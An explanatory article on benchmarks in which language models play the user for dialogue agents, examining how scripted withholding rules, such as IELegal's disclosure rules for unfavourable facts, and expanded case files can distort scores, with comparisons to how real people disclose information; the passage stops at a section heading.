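# Language Models as Simulated Users: How Scripted Withholding and Expanded Case Records Distort Tests of Dialogue Agents

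## How does a benchmark work when a language model plays the user?

A dialogue agent is a program that does a job by talking with a person, such as taking a patient's history, rebooking a flight or interviewing someone who needs a lawyer. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. The person's side of a conversation is hard to write in advance, because each message depends on what the agent has just written. Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model, called the simulated user, to play the person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's use in customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction.

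### One test conversation

A test of this kind starts from a case file, the set of facts that the simulated user has to work with. Take an invented example in which the agent acts as lawyer and the simulated user plays a warehouse worker who has lost her job. Her case file holds five facts:

1. She worked for the company for six years.
2. Her manager dismissed her by text message on 3 March.
3. The company gave her no written reason.
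4. Eight days before the dismissal she had complained about a blocked fire exit.
5. In January she had received a written warning for lateness.

The warning is an unfavourable fact. It harms her legal position because the company can cite it as the reason for the dismissal.

The test builder puts the file into the simulated user's prompt, along with a brief description of the client's manner and a disclosure rule, which governs what she reveals and when. In this case, she mentions the warning only if the lawyer asks about her disciplinary record. The agent receives none of this. Its prompt states that a client is waiting and that it must write a legal memo after at most ten questions.

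The client first writes that her boss sacked her by text on 3 March, and asks whether that is legal. The agent asks how long she had worked there, and she answers six years. It asks whether the company gave a reason in writing, and she says it did not. It asks whether anything unusual had happened at work in the weeks before, and she mentions her complaint about the fire exit. Each model reads the whole conversation so far before writing a new message. The agent then stops asking questions and writes its memo, concluding that the dismissal looks like retaliation for a safety complaint and that the client has a strong claim.

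The case file then also serves as the answer key. The memo includes four of the five facts, so coverage, the share of facts in the key that the agent recovered, is 80%. A program can count facts that have a fixed form, such as dates and sums. Where the wording varies, builders use a judge model, another language model that grades the transcript or the memo against a list of criteria. A judge model might also mark down the legal reasoning, because the memo describes the claim as strong without addressing the warning.

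*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a full-scale test of this kind, built from 461 published Chinese and US court opinions. For each case, legal annotators wrote roughly twelve facts in two versions. One version gives what the client believes, in everyday language, and the other gives what the court found. The simulated client answers only from the beliefs. The agent can either question the client or submit a memo, and the interview lasts at most ten turns. A panel of judge models then checks the dialogue and the memo against both versions.

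The panel scores the agent's questions separately from the facts it recovers. An agent can get many of the facts into its memo without asking the questions that a lawyer should ask. GLM-5.1, one of the 26 models compared, recovered 77% of the facts but met only 36% of the experts' criteria for follow-up and verification questions. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on legal case documents, sorts the client's facts into favourable, neutral and unfavourable ones and scores the agent on how much of the whole set it recovers.

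### Why builders simulate users

The usual reason for not hiring people to play the client is that expert human data is expensive and hard to scale (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *MIRRORBENCH*). By comparison, one retail conversation in the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* cost 38 US cents for the agent and 23 for the simulated user (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). DLawBench needs nearly 48,000 interviews to test 26 agents on every case with each of four client manners, from cooperative to adversarial.

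The other advantage of a simulated user is repeatability. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) reviews the alternatives. Stored test questions are the same in every run but cannot react to the agent. Human participants react, but they tire and learn during a study, so a second run differs from the first. Trials on a live service reach many users, but researchers have little control over who those users are, and a bad new version may harm them. A simulated user reacts to the agent and still starts every conversation from the same instructions.

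Simulated users are older than large language models. In 2007, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues described one in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. It exchanged coded dialogue acts instead of free text. Its goal consisted of constraints (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and requests (the bar's name, address and phone number). Its agenda was a stack of things still to say, in order of priority, and at each turn it took one or more items off the top. If the system under test offered a wine bar and asked about price, hand-set rules added a correction and a price preference to the stack, with the correction on top. The team trained a dialogue system on some 60,000 simulated conversations and then tested it with 40 people. It found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues. Anyone could tell from the rules what such a simulator would disclose, but *MUSE*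 (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese-speaking users, describes handwritten rules of this kind as laborious to build and hard to extend to new domains.

With a language model, the builder describes the customer in a paragraph and gets fluent replies to anything the agent writes, but loses control over the customer's behaviour. The weaknesses Balog and Zhai list include invented behaviour and the difficulty of holding these simulators to human limits such as a poor memory. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has since brought back the stack by having the language model update an explicit agenda before writing the customer's next message.

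### τ-bench

The main comparisons between simulated users and people use τ-bench, which has 165 tasks, 115 from an online shop and 50 from an airline. The agent gets a policy document, with rules such as which tickets a customer may change, and software tools that read and alter the company's database. The simulated user, originally GPT-4, gets a short instruction that the agent never sees. One retail instruction casts it as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

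The conversation normally runs until the simulated user sends a stop signal. A program then makes two checks, without a judge model. It compares the final database with the single state that the annotators defined as correct, and it searches the agent's messages for required strings, in this task the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks. Since the method works only if each instruction leads to one possible outcome, the builders ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty conversation can still pass, for example one in which the agent issues a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

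Both models write something slightly different on every run, so an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. The benchmark averages this over tasks. An agent that solved a task in six of eight attempts gets 75% for *k* = 1 but only 15/28, or 54%, for *k* = 2. GPT-4o, the best agent in the original experiments, managed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and less than 25% at *k* = 8. Some of that inconsistency may come from the simulated user, whose messages vary as well. The metric does not separate the two.

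Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page that accompanies a set of agent evaluations, reports grading or specification errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

The simulated user's measured error rate depends on how errors are counted. Yao and colleagues tried four ways of running the simulated user on the airline tasks, read 50 failed conversations for each, and attributed at most 4% of the failures to it. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in the successor benchmark *τ²-Bench*, report a much higher error rate of 40% for the simulated user in the retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In their new telecom tasks, where the simulated user operates a mock phone and has less room to improvise, the rate is 16%, with 6% critical. The figures come from different domains, and Yao and colleagues looked only at failed conversations.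 Their count therefore misses conversations in which the agent succeeded because the simulated user revealed something it should have withheld.

### Validity, robustness and calibration

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. With these benchmarks, the conclusion is usually about people. A developer may infer that an agent with a 60% success rate would solve about 60% of real customers' problems, or, more modestly, that it would serve them better than an agent with 50%. Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. They point to tests of search engines, where incomplete answer keys tend to have little effect on how the systems compare. That supports the more modest inference, provided that the simulated user's faults affect all agents about equally. They may not, because an agent that asks few questions gains more from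 a talkative simulated user than a thorough agent does.

Robustness is narrower than validity. A score is robust if it stays about the same when the simulator changes. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the τ-bench agent, changed the model that played the user, and found that the agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points. A robust score can still be invalid if all the simulators share a behavior that real users lack.

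Calibration concerns the match between an agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people, level by level of task difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues express the mismatch as a calibration error,

$$\sum_i w_i \,\bigl| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \bigr|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level *i* and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones the agent succeeds 90% of the time with simulated users and 80% with people; on the hard ones, 20% and 30%. Overall success is 55% on both sides, and a comparison of the averages would find nothing wrong. The calibration error is 10 points, because an overestimate at one level does not cancel an underestimate at another. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions when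 people took over the user's part.

### Why an error in the user is harder to repair

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between using a language model to write the user's turns and using one to judge the result. Suppose the judge model in the dismissal case overlooks the fire exit in the memo and reports coverage of 60% instead of 80%. The transcript and memo still exist, so someone can correct the figure by rereading them or giving them to a different judge model. Hathidara and colleagues found that scores shift with the choice of judge, so they recommend reporting scores from several judges.

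Suppose instead that the simulated client mentions the January warning in her first message. The agent copies it into the memo, coverage rises to 100%, and any competent judge will confirm that figure. But we can't tell from this interview whether the agent would have asked about her disciplinary record, because it didn't need to. It is just as damaging if the client denies the warning when the agent asks her directly, because the agent loses marks despite a good question and bases its later questions on a false answer. Rescoring can't fix either error, because the transcript doesn't contain the conversation that a real client would have had. The builder has to correct the simulated user and run the interview again.

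Zheng and colleagues tested one agent on a corrected version of the τ-bench tasks, first with the standard simulated user and then with their agenda-driven one. Both simulated users ran on the same large Qwen3 model. With the new user, the agent's success rate rose from 50% to 64% on the retail tasks but fell from 47% to 42% on the airline tasks, although a judge model rated the new user as more faithful to its instructions in both domains. A more faithful user can therefore raise or lower the score. They consider success rates a poor measure of a simulator because a simulated user that reveals its constraints too early, or invents details, can steer the agent to success.

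Two faults on the user's side can distort a score in this way. The simulated user may reveal or hide facts in a pattern that comes from its prompt or model rather than from human behaviour. The case file may also contain details that a language model made up because the original court judgment or clinical note had too little detail to sustain a conversation.

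## How is a simulated user made to hold back unfavourable facts?

The first of these faults starts with the disclosure rule. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) name oversharing as one of the two most common problems with simulated patients, along with behaviour that varies too little. To make a simulated user keep something back, a builder therefore has to decide which facts it should hide and what kind of question should bring them out. IELegal, a legal benchmark, has a rule written specifically for unfavourable facts. Wang and colleagues, who built it, print the prompts and a worked example, so readers can follow the rule from the source record to the client's reply.

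### How a criminal record becomes a client

IELegal's cases come from CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal cases, each with a description of the facts. The benchmark has 1,000 cases in its basic form and another 1,000 in which a language model has expanded the record.

First, a language model removes sentencing and legal conclusions from the description, leaving only the events. GPT-4o-mini then extracts the time, the place, the people involved and a list of events, which become the answer key. Finally, the model acts as an experienced judge considering the case from the defendant's side and sorts the facts into three lists. A fact is negative if it may increase the defendant's legal exposure or penalty, positive if it may help secure an acquittal or a successful defence, and neutral if it makes no significant difference.

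In the printed example, a defendant named Lu stopped Zhou's car at the entrance to a residential complex at about ten in the evening on 16 May 2014. They argued over a referral fee that Zhou owed Lu, and Lu punched Zhou in the face. The model labelled the punch and Zhou's injuries negative. It labelled the unpaid fee positive because it helps explain Lu's motivation, and the late hour positive because eyewitnesses may be less reliable at night. It put the exact time, the location and the names of the parties on the neutral list.

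These labels determine what the client will hide, and several are doubtful even in this short case. The time of the incident is on two lists, once as a neutral clock time and once as a point in Lu's favour. A prosecutor could present the unpaid fee as the motive for an assault, so the model might equally have labelled it negative. One of the five extracted events, that Lu stopped the car, is on no list, although it suggests that Lu went looking for the confrontation. The extraction step also graded Zhou's injuries as "second degree", which does not appear in the record as printed. Wang and colleagues do not report having a lawyer check the labels.

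The labelling prompt is also narrower than the paper's definition of negative information, which includes facts that could damage a person's image or well-being. The prompt covers only how a fact affects the outcome of the case. For example, a defendant's alibi might be that he was with a lover at the time. Because the alibi helps his case, it is labelled positive and the simulated client will talk about it freely, even though a real defendant might be very reluctant to mention it.

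### The client's four rules

The model that plays the client receives the case description, the three lists and four rules:

1. If a question directly and explicitly concerns negative information, answer it honestly.
2. If a question does not directly or precisely target negative information, the answer may omit or partly conceal it.
3. Answer all questions about positive or neutral information truthfully and completely.
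4. If the case materials do not mention something, answer "I don't know".

No reply may be longer than 30 Chinese characters, which is enough for about one sentence.

Suppose the agent, acting as Lu's lawyer, asks what happened that evening. Rule 2 allows the client to reply that Zhou owed money and that the two of them argued. If the agent then asks "Did you hit him?", rule 1 requires the client to admit the punch. It is unclear which rule applies to a question such as "Was anyone hurt?", because it touches on the injuries without mentioning a punch, and Wang and colleagues do not define "directly and explicitly". The client model has to apply one rule or the other as it writes the reply, with the negative facts in its prompt, and the result may differ on the next run.

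Rule 2 gives the model further discretion because it permits the client to conceal the fact but doesn't require it. One model might hide the punch at every opportunity and another might confess in its first message, and both would be following the rules. How much the client withholds therefore depends on the model playing it. Wang and colleagues do not name that model or report how often it followed the rules.

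The remaining rules also have side effects. Rule 3 requires complete answers, but in a case with a dozen events, a complete answer to an open question won't fit into 30 characters, so the client has to drop neutral and favourable facts too. Rule 4 keeps the client from inventing things, but it also leaves the client unable to answer some questions about its own life. Lu would know whether he or she had been drinking that evening, but the record doesn't mention it, so the client answers "I don't know", and the agent has used a turn on a sensible question without learning anything. The stopped car is on none of the three lists, so the first three rules don't cover it. Rule 4 doesn't apply either, because the case description mentions the car. The client model therefore has no instruction on whether to reveal it.

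### The formal model

Wang and colleagues also describe the conversation mathematically. The user holds a set of facts $\mathcal{I}$, divided into positive, neutral and negative subsets $\mathcal{I}^+$, $\mathcal{I}^0$ and $\mathcal{I}^-$. By round $t$ the agent has gathered a set of facts $\hat{\mathcal{I}}_{t-1}$ and has the earlier dialogue $\mathcal{D}_{1:t-1}$ to go on. It uses both to write a question:

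$$q_t = Q(\hat{\mathcal{I}}_{t-1}, \mathcal{D}_{1:t-1}).$$

The user then interprets the question, settling on something that the agent seems to be asking about. This target is

$$x_t = f_u(q_t), \qquad x_t \sim \mathcal{P}_u,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_u$ is a probability distribution over the ways in which this particular user might understand a question. The reply depends on that interpretation, on the facts and on the dialogue so far:

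$$v_t = V(x_t, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{D}_{1:t-1}).$$

The agent extracts any new facts $i_t$ from the reply and adds them to its collection, $\hat{\mathcal{I}}_t = \hat{\mathcal{I}}_{t-1} \cup i_t$.

The interpretation step introduces the user's reluctance. Wang and colleagues assume that a user is more likely to respond to a question if its target seems favourable or neutral, and more likely to ignore or deflect it if the target seems sensitive. They also assume that the user will disclose a negative fact once a question is appropriate and specific enough.

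Wang and colleagues did not estimate the functions $f_u$, $\mathcal{P}_u$ and $V$ from data. They used no transcripts of lawyers with clients, and state that their dataset involves no human subjects. To justify the three categories, they cite social psychology, particularly work on self-presentation, the way people manage the impression they make on others. That research may well support a general tendency to share flattering facts and withhold damaging ones, but it doesn't follow that a defendant will admit to throwing a punch when the lawyer asks the right question. The benchmark depends on that assumption more than on any other.

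The four rules also differ from the model they are supposed to implement. In the model, users are less likely to answer a question the more sensitive it seems, but the rules require the client to be honest precisely when the agent asks most bluntly about a damaging fact. Users in the model volunteer favourable facts, whereas the rules cover only answers to questions. The disclosure of neutral facts depends on context in the model, but under rule 3 the client always gives them in full. Results obtained with the rules therefore do not test the formal model or the psychology behind it.

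### The Gaussian-mixture experiment

Wang and colleagues first tried out their approach in a simulation without any language. Facts are numbers here, and three bell curves (Gaussian distributions) on a number line represent positive, neutral and negative information. What the user tends to disclose is a weighted mixture of the three:

$$\mathcal{P}_u(x) = \sum_{c \in \{+,0,-\}} w_u^c \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_u^c, \Sigma_u^c), \qquad (w_u^+, w_u^0, w_u^-) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(3, 2, 1).$$

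Each curve has a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$, and the weights $w$ are the shares of the three categories. A Dirichlet distribution generates random shares that add up to one, with averages proportional to its parameters. With parameters of 3, 2 and 1, the shares average 1/2 for positive, 1/3 for neutral and 1/6 for negative information. The truth the agent has to discover consists of the same curves with equal shares of 1/3. A user with the skewed shares is called "biased", and one whose shares match the truth is called "unbiased".

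In each round, the agent sends a number as its question. The user draws a value from $\mathcal{P}_u$, finds which of the curves it most probably came from, and replies with a new value from that curve. The agent then fits three curves of its own to all the replies so far. Wang and colleagues pair each fitted curve with a true one and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero if they are identical. The score is the average over the three pairs, so lower is better.

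Wang and colleagues compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the divergence with one that asked random questions. Averaged over ten runs, the trained agent kept the divergence at about 0.01 with both kinds of user. The random agent did far worse with the biased user, and its divergence rose from 3.36 to 3.51 during the dialogue. They conclude that learned questioning is robust to disclosure bias.

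The published equations make that gap hard to explain. The user's value comes from $\mathcal{P}_u$, whose formula doesn't contain the question. If the program worked as the equations describe, replies to a clever question and a random one would come from the same distribution, and training could not help. Either the program used the question in a way the equations omit, or the gap comes from another part of the set-up, such as the curve fitting.

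The score also measures the bias poorly. A biased user differs from an unbiased one only in the shares, which the score ignores; it compares only the centres and spreads of the curves, pair by pair. To do well, the agent needs enough negative replies to locate the negative curve, and it will usually get them because this user answers every question and never evades or lies. A 500-step training episode in which a sixth of the replies are negative provides more than 80 of them, whereas a training interview in the legal benchmark lasts only ten rounds.

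Even without these problems, the experiment could not show how people disclose information. Wang and colleagues chose the parameters 3, 2 and 1 to express the idea that users favour positive facts. They gave positive information the widest curve because they assume that people vary more in what they disclose about it. The experiment starts from these assumptions, so its results cannot confirm them. At most, it could show that a learning algorithm can handle the kind of bias built into the experiment. Wang and colleagues do call it a controlled testbed and acknowledge that it does not change over time as a real conversation does.

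### Other disclosure rules

Most other builders deal with facts that the user has merely left unsaid, and their rules do not distinguish between harmless and harmful ones. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) builds VagueBench by removing information from real requests to a commercial assistant. One simulated user types only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at around $120 per person and preferably with a private room. Each hidden fact has trigger words, such as "budget", "price" and "spending" for the budget, and the simulated user releases the fact if the agent's question matches it in meaning. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" would release the budget. A question that matches two facts releases both.

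de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQuest*, ration information more strictly. Their simulated user has a goal and five constraints, for example a small budget, and opens with a vague request for help. It may reveal at most one piece of information per message, in a single short sentence, and if the agent asks several questions at once it answers only the first. The prompt presents the conversation as a guessing game, in which the simulated user should make the other side ask as many questions as possible.

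In *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts as a personal assistant with access to simulated e-mail, calendars and other services. The simulated user is given only information the agent can't find there, such as the preferred time for a family dinner, and in most tasks that is a single item. Yang and colleagues limit the user to clarification and give it a "passive, lazy" character. It never volunteers anything, answers yes-or-no questions with a yes or a no, and reveals nothing in response to "can you tell me more". The one exception is that the user may correct a specific wrong value if the agent announces it before acting on it, such as a 30-minute length for a meeting that should last an hour.

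*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates psychiatric interviews and separates the decision to disclose from the writing of the reply. A first model call compares the agent's question with the patient's profile and returns the one item the question targets, or "none". The items are symptoms and other diagnostic facts, such as how long the symptoms have lasted. A second call writes the reply. It is given the dialogue and the selected item, phrased beforehand in everyday words, but not the rest of the profile.

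Mohta and colleagues also make disclosure depend on the clinician's manner. In their virtual patient, a training tool for psychiatrists, a hidden fact becomes available only if a specific condition is met and the patient's trust has reached a threshold. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when the clinician is neutral and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The work is in progress, and they report no results yet. They also describe a simulator by Schlager and colleagues in which the patient gradually reveals medical facts under repeated, targeted questioning.

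| Simulated user | Who decides that a question is direct enough? | Hidden facts available to the model writing the reply | Reply if the question falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| IELegal | The client model, while writing its reply | All | Omission or partial concealment |
| VagueBench | The user model, while writing its reply, with trigger words as a guide | All | A stock deflection |
| InfoQuest | The user model, while writing its reply | All, along with the scoring checklist | A complaint that the message is too vague, or a hint |
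| MultiVerse | The user model, while writing its reply | All | "I don't know", "I don't care" or a refusal |
| DIPSY | A separate model call before the reply | The selected item | Uncertainty or a denial |
| State-aware virtual patient | A check of the condition and the trust level before the reply | Those already unlocked | A reply without the locked fact |

### How errors enter

Wrong labels are a problem mainly for IELegal, since the other question-based rules treat all hidden facts alike. But treating them alike means that sensitive facts are no harder to obtain than others. DIPSY makes something close to a judgement about sensitivity only for the patient's opening line. Experts marked 25 of the 84 symptoms in the underlying database as ones that patients are unlikely to present as their reason for coming, and the simulated patient never opens with one of those. After that, it reveals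 any symptom when asked, so it will mention suicidal thoughts as readily as poor sleep. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not assess empathy or rapport, which can affect how much a real patient discloses. With a trust threshold, a builder can make one fact harder to obtain than another, but someone still has to set the threshold for each fact, and Mohta and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs.

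Leaks are most likely when the model that writes the reply has all the hidden facts in its prompt, because only an instruction keeps it from revealing them. In InfoQuest, a leak can even be part of the design. The simulated user is given the checklist items that are still open and must steer the agent towards the next one if the agent is stuck. In a conversation printed by de Oliveira and colleagues, the user is an influencer who wants to reach people interested in mental health. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, gives one long list of general advice after another and never asks about the influencer's circumstances. The user still reveals two of the five constraints, that time is short and that staying authentic matters. A separate judge model updates the checklist after every message from the agent, and its errors can change what the user discloses later. If it wrongly ticks off the budget, the simulated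 user has less reason to steer the conversation there.

The correction rule in MultiVerse gives an agent another way to get hidden information. An agent that announces "I'm booking it for 30 minutes" may learn the right duration without asking. Yang and colleagues accept this, noting that hidden information can come out without a direct question. This is realistic enough in a conversation with an assistant, but in a legal interview a similar rule would let the agent collect facts by guessing wrong.

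DIPSY's second call cannot reveal the rest of the profile because it receives only the item that the first call selects. The first call can still make mistakes. If it matches a question about concentration to the item on sleep, the patient will describe a symptom that the agent didn't ask about. It can also select only one item, so a question that covers two topics is only partly answered. Shin and colleagues limit this problem by instructing the agent to ask about one thing at a time.

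The opposite error is to refuse a fair question, which does more harm if the refusal sounds like an answer. Suppose VagueBench's simulated user fails to recognise "Is this a special occasion?" as a question about the business dinner. It then picks a deflection, which may be "I don't have particular preferences". That statement is false, and the agent may reasonably stop asking after hearing it. MultiVerse's "I don't care" carries the same risk if the simulated user overlooks an item in its file. An InfoQuest user who ignores the second of two questions does less harm, because the agent can ask it again.

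Clinicians disagreed about a related case, in which a simulated patient denies having a symptom that its profile doesn't list. Three clinical psychologists rated 46 DIPSY conversations for fidelity to the patient's profile on a scale from 1 to 5. Two gave averages of 4.87 and 4.75. The third gave 3.93, because this rater counted such denials as violations. Shin and colleagues kept the behaviour, arguing that each profile meets the full diagnostic criteria for its disorder, so any other symptom can safely be treated as absent. That works for a complete profile, but IELegal's files come from short court descriptions that omit many true facts, so a defendant who denied everything not in the file would often be wrong. "I don't know" is the safer reply there, although it makes the defendant seem strangely ignorant.

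Trust thresholds also let a simulated user refuse to answer a clear question. A clinician who asks a simulated patient directly about suicidal thoughts may get no answer because the system classified an earlier remark as dismissive. The refusal is fair feedback if the remark was dismissive. But if the clinician was only being brief, the system has misjudged the tone, and asking a better question will not help.

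Some builders have checked for such errors. Human reviewers read 100 MultiVerse conversations and found no breach of the simulated user's guidelines in 97 of them. Zhang and colleagues had two people read 50 turns from VagueBench and decide which hidden facts each reply disclosed. Their decisions largely matched the output of the model that extracts those facts for scoring (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.8). This supports the count of disclosed facts but does not show whether the question warranted the answer. Checking that would require comparing each question with the facts that the user still held back. The MultiVerse audit comes closer to such a check, but its result does not apply to IELegal, because a simulated defendant faces a difficult decision about what counts as a direct question almost every time the lawyer asks about the offence, while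 a user who only has to supply a missing dinner time, and has no reason to hide it, seldom does.

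## Do people withhold information the way simulated users do?

People leave facts unsaid for different reasons, and a good question does not overcome all of them. The disclosure rules above model only one behaviour, in which a fact stays hidden until the agent asks a good enough question.

Suppose the warehouse worker doesn't tell her lawyer about the written warning her employer gave her for lateness in January. She may not realise that it is relevant to her dismissal in March, or she may have forgotten it. She may be ashamed of it, or afraid that the lawyer will turn her case down. She may not trust the lawyer to keep it confidential, or she may have decided to lie. The table shows how she might respond to a direct question in each case, and whether a simulated client could do the same under a rule like IELegal's, which lets the client hide unfavourable facts unless asked about them directly.

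| Why she hasn't mentioned the warning | Likely answer to "Did you ever get a written warning?" | Can the rule represent this? |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know that it matters | Yes | Only for unfavourable facts |
| She has forgotten it | No, in good faith | No |
| She is ashamed of it | Yes, perhaps playing it down | Yes |
| She fears the consequences | An evasive reply, until the lawyer explains what the warning means for her case | No, because a direct question is always enough |
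| She distrusts the listener | It depends on who is asking, and how | No, because only the question counts |
| She has decided to lie | No | No, because the rule requires honesty |

These answers are guesses about an invented client, but the rule fits only one row well, the one for a person who is embarrassed and honest. It overstates how well direct questions work on someone who has forgotten, is frightened or is lying. It also limits withholding to facts that harm the client's case. A client who doesn't know what matters in law may just as easily leave out her complaint about the blocked fire exit, the most useful fact in her file. Under IELegal's rule, she would give that fact to any lawyer who asked about it, however vaguely.

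Some simulated patients do separate these causes. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests agents that prepare patients to leave hospital, has one personality that openly doubts the clinician's knowledge and motives and another that plays down symptoms. PatientSim, an earlier simulator of emergency patients, varies the patient's recall independently of personality. In *PatientAct* (2026), which simulates therapy clients, every item in the profile has a disclosure level between 1 and 4. The client starts a session at 2.5, willing to talk about general mood and obvious changes in behaviour, and shares the most painful memories only at 4. The profile also marks topics, such as shame or trauma, that make the client visibly uncomfortable if the therapist raises them too early. That discomfort can alert the therapist that something is missing, while an IELegal client can leave out the punch without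 giving any such sign.

In *PsyInterviewee*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) keep the simulated patient's clinical facts fixed and let the interviewer's behaviour affect only how much the patient discloses and in what manner. They call a simulator "faithful but rigid" if it gets the facts right but reacts the same way to support and to pressure when the situation calls for a change. To test for this, they asked each simulated patient matched questions in a neutral, a comforting and a pressing manner. Their simulator had the highest average scores of the five they compared, both for sticking to the facts and for adapting to the interviewer. Two judge models gave those scores, so the result does not show that real patients react to comfort and pressure as the simulated ones do.

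### Omission without concealment

A small experiment shows how much people can leave out even when they have nothing to hide. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 undergraduates, eight studying law and eight with no legal background. The students had two minutes to read the claims and facts of a real Chinese civil case. Each student then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, describing the case in detail from the plaintiff's side and asking whether the court would support the claims. Legal experts had marked the key details, those that bore on the points in dispute.

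The students without legal training included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for the law students. Their messages were almost as long, averaging 158 tokens (word fragments) compared with 174, so they gave more of their space to other things. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that legal knowledge helps people pick out the facts that matter.

The experiment can't fully separate knowing what matters from remembering it, since law students may remember a case better because they understand it. With eight people in each group, the size of the gap is also uncertain. The students were retelling a stranger's case after a brief look. A real plaintiff has lived through the events and will remember many of them better, but may have reasons to keep some of them quiet. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a person who is trying to be complete can still leave out facts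 that decide a case. It does not show how often clients conceal things from lawyers.

This kind of omission needs a different disclosure rule. LexPilot's simulated user receives the key facts and answers whatever the agent asks about them, whether the answer helps or harms the plaintiff's claim. The benchmark's opening conversations are less realistic in which facts they omit. The experts removed details needed to resolve the legal dispute until a definite conclusion was no longer possible, whereas the students' omissions depended on what they happened to remember and think important.

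Patients also leave out things that a label such as "unfavourable" would miss. According to *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026), patients often do not disclose fears, misconceptions or practical barriers to treatment unless a clinician draws them out skilfully. A patient who can't get to the clinic every week may be embarrassed, or may not think of transport as a medical matter. Misconceptions are harder to ask about. A patient who believes that antibiotics should stop once the fever has gone isn't hiding anything, because the patient takes the belief to be a fact. Asking "How long do you plan to take these?" might reveal the belief, but "Is there anything you haven't told me?" will not.

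What people disclose also depends on whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) reports a study in which people described their symptoms less well to an AI than to medical professionals. This matters for any benchmark that takes its disclosure rule from research on human doctors or lawyers, because patients may tell the AI agent under test less than they would tell a doctor, even if they have nothing to hide.

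### Can a model predict what a particular person will share?

Instead of giving a simulated user a fixed rule for what to withhold, a builder could try describing the person and letting the model infer what that person would disclose. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this approach against the answers of 1,000 real people, 200 from each of five published studies on privacy and AI. The studies covered health consultations, chatbots, AI agents and group chats. Each participant had answered seven to ten questions about sharing data, such as how often they gave a chatbot their name, email address or phone number. *PrivacySim* then measured how closely nine language models reproduced these answers.

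The models received different combinations of each person's demographics, previous experience with AI, and stated attitudes to privacy. On a four- or five-point scale, a model's answer counted as correct only if it matched the person's own answer exactly. On a scale from 0 to 100, it had to fall within 15 points of it.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when given a person's experience and attitudes, compared with 20% for random guessing on a five-point scale. That information raised average accuracy across models from about 35% to 38.6%. Larger models, longer reasoning, and prompts to reason with an established theory of privacy decisions made almost no difference.

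Stated attitudes were a weak guide to what people share. In many comparisons, models given only a person's attitudes did worse than models given only the person's experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. One participant agreed that it is bothersome when online companies ask for personal information, yet reported often sharing personal identifiers with chatbots. A model that relied on the first answer to predict the second would underestimate how much this person shares. Builders also give a simulated user a cue about attitude when they write "this client is guarded" in a prompt.

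When the models had no information about the person, they usually defaulted to an average user. Accuracy across four of the models was then 40% for people with middling concern and experience, but 34% for the two groups most concerned about privacy. Those groups shared less than the models predicted. Adding the personal information raised accuracy to 42% for one of them, concerned people with moderate AI experience. It helped least with people who used AI heavily and said they were not very concerned. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models treat familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share, when these users may be more careful than the models predict.

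The test is stricter than a benchmark needs, because a benchmark doesn't have to predict each individual if its simulated users as a group disclose about as much as real ones and vary about as much. An answer one step away on a five-point scale might be good enough for that. But the test is also easier in one way, since filling in a questionnaire is much simpler than deciding, sentence by sentence, what to tell a lawyer. The participants were also reporting their habits and preferences rather than being observed in conversation. Even so, the results show that a short description of a person's attitude is a poor basis for deciding what that person will reveal. The four models that Flemings and Annavaram examined most closely did worst on the questions about health consultations.

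### Simulated patients who say too much

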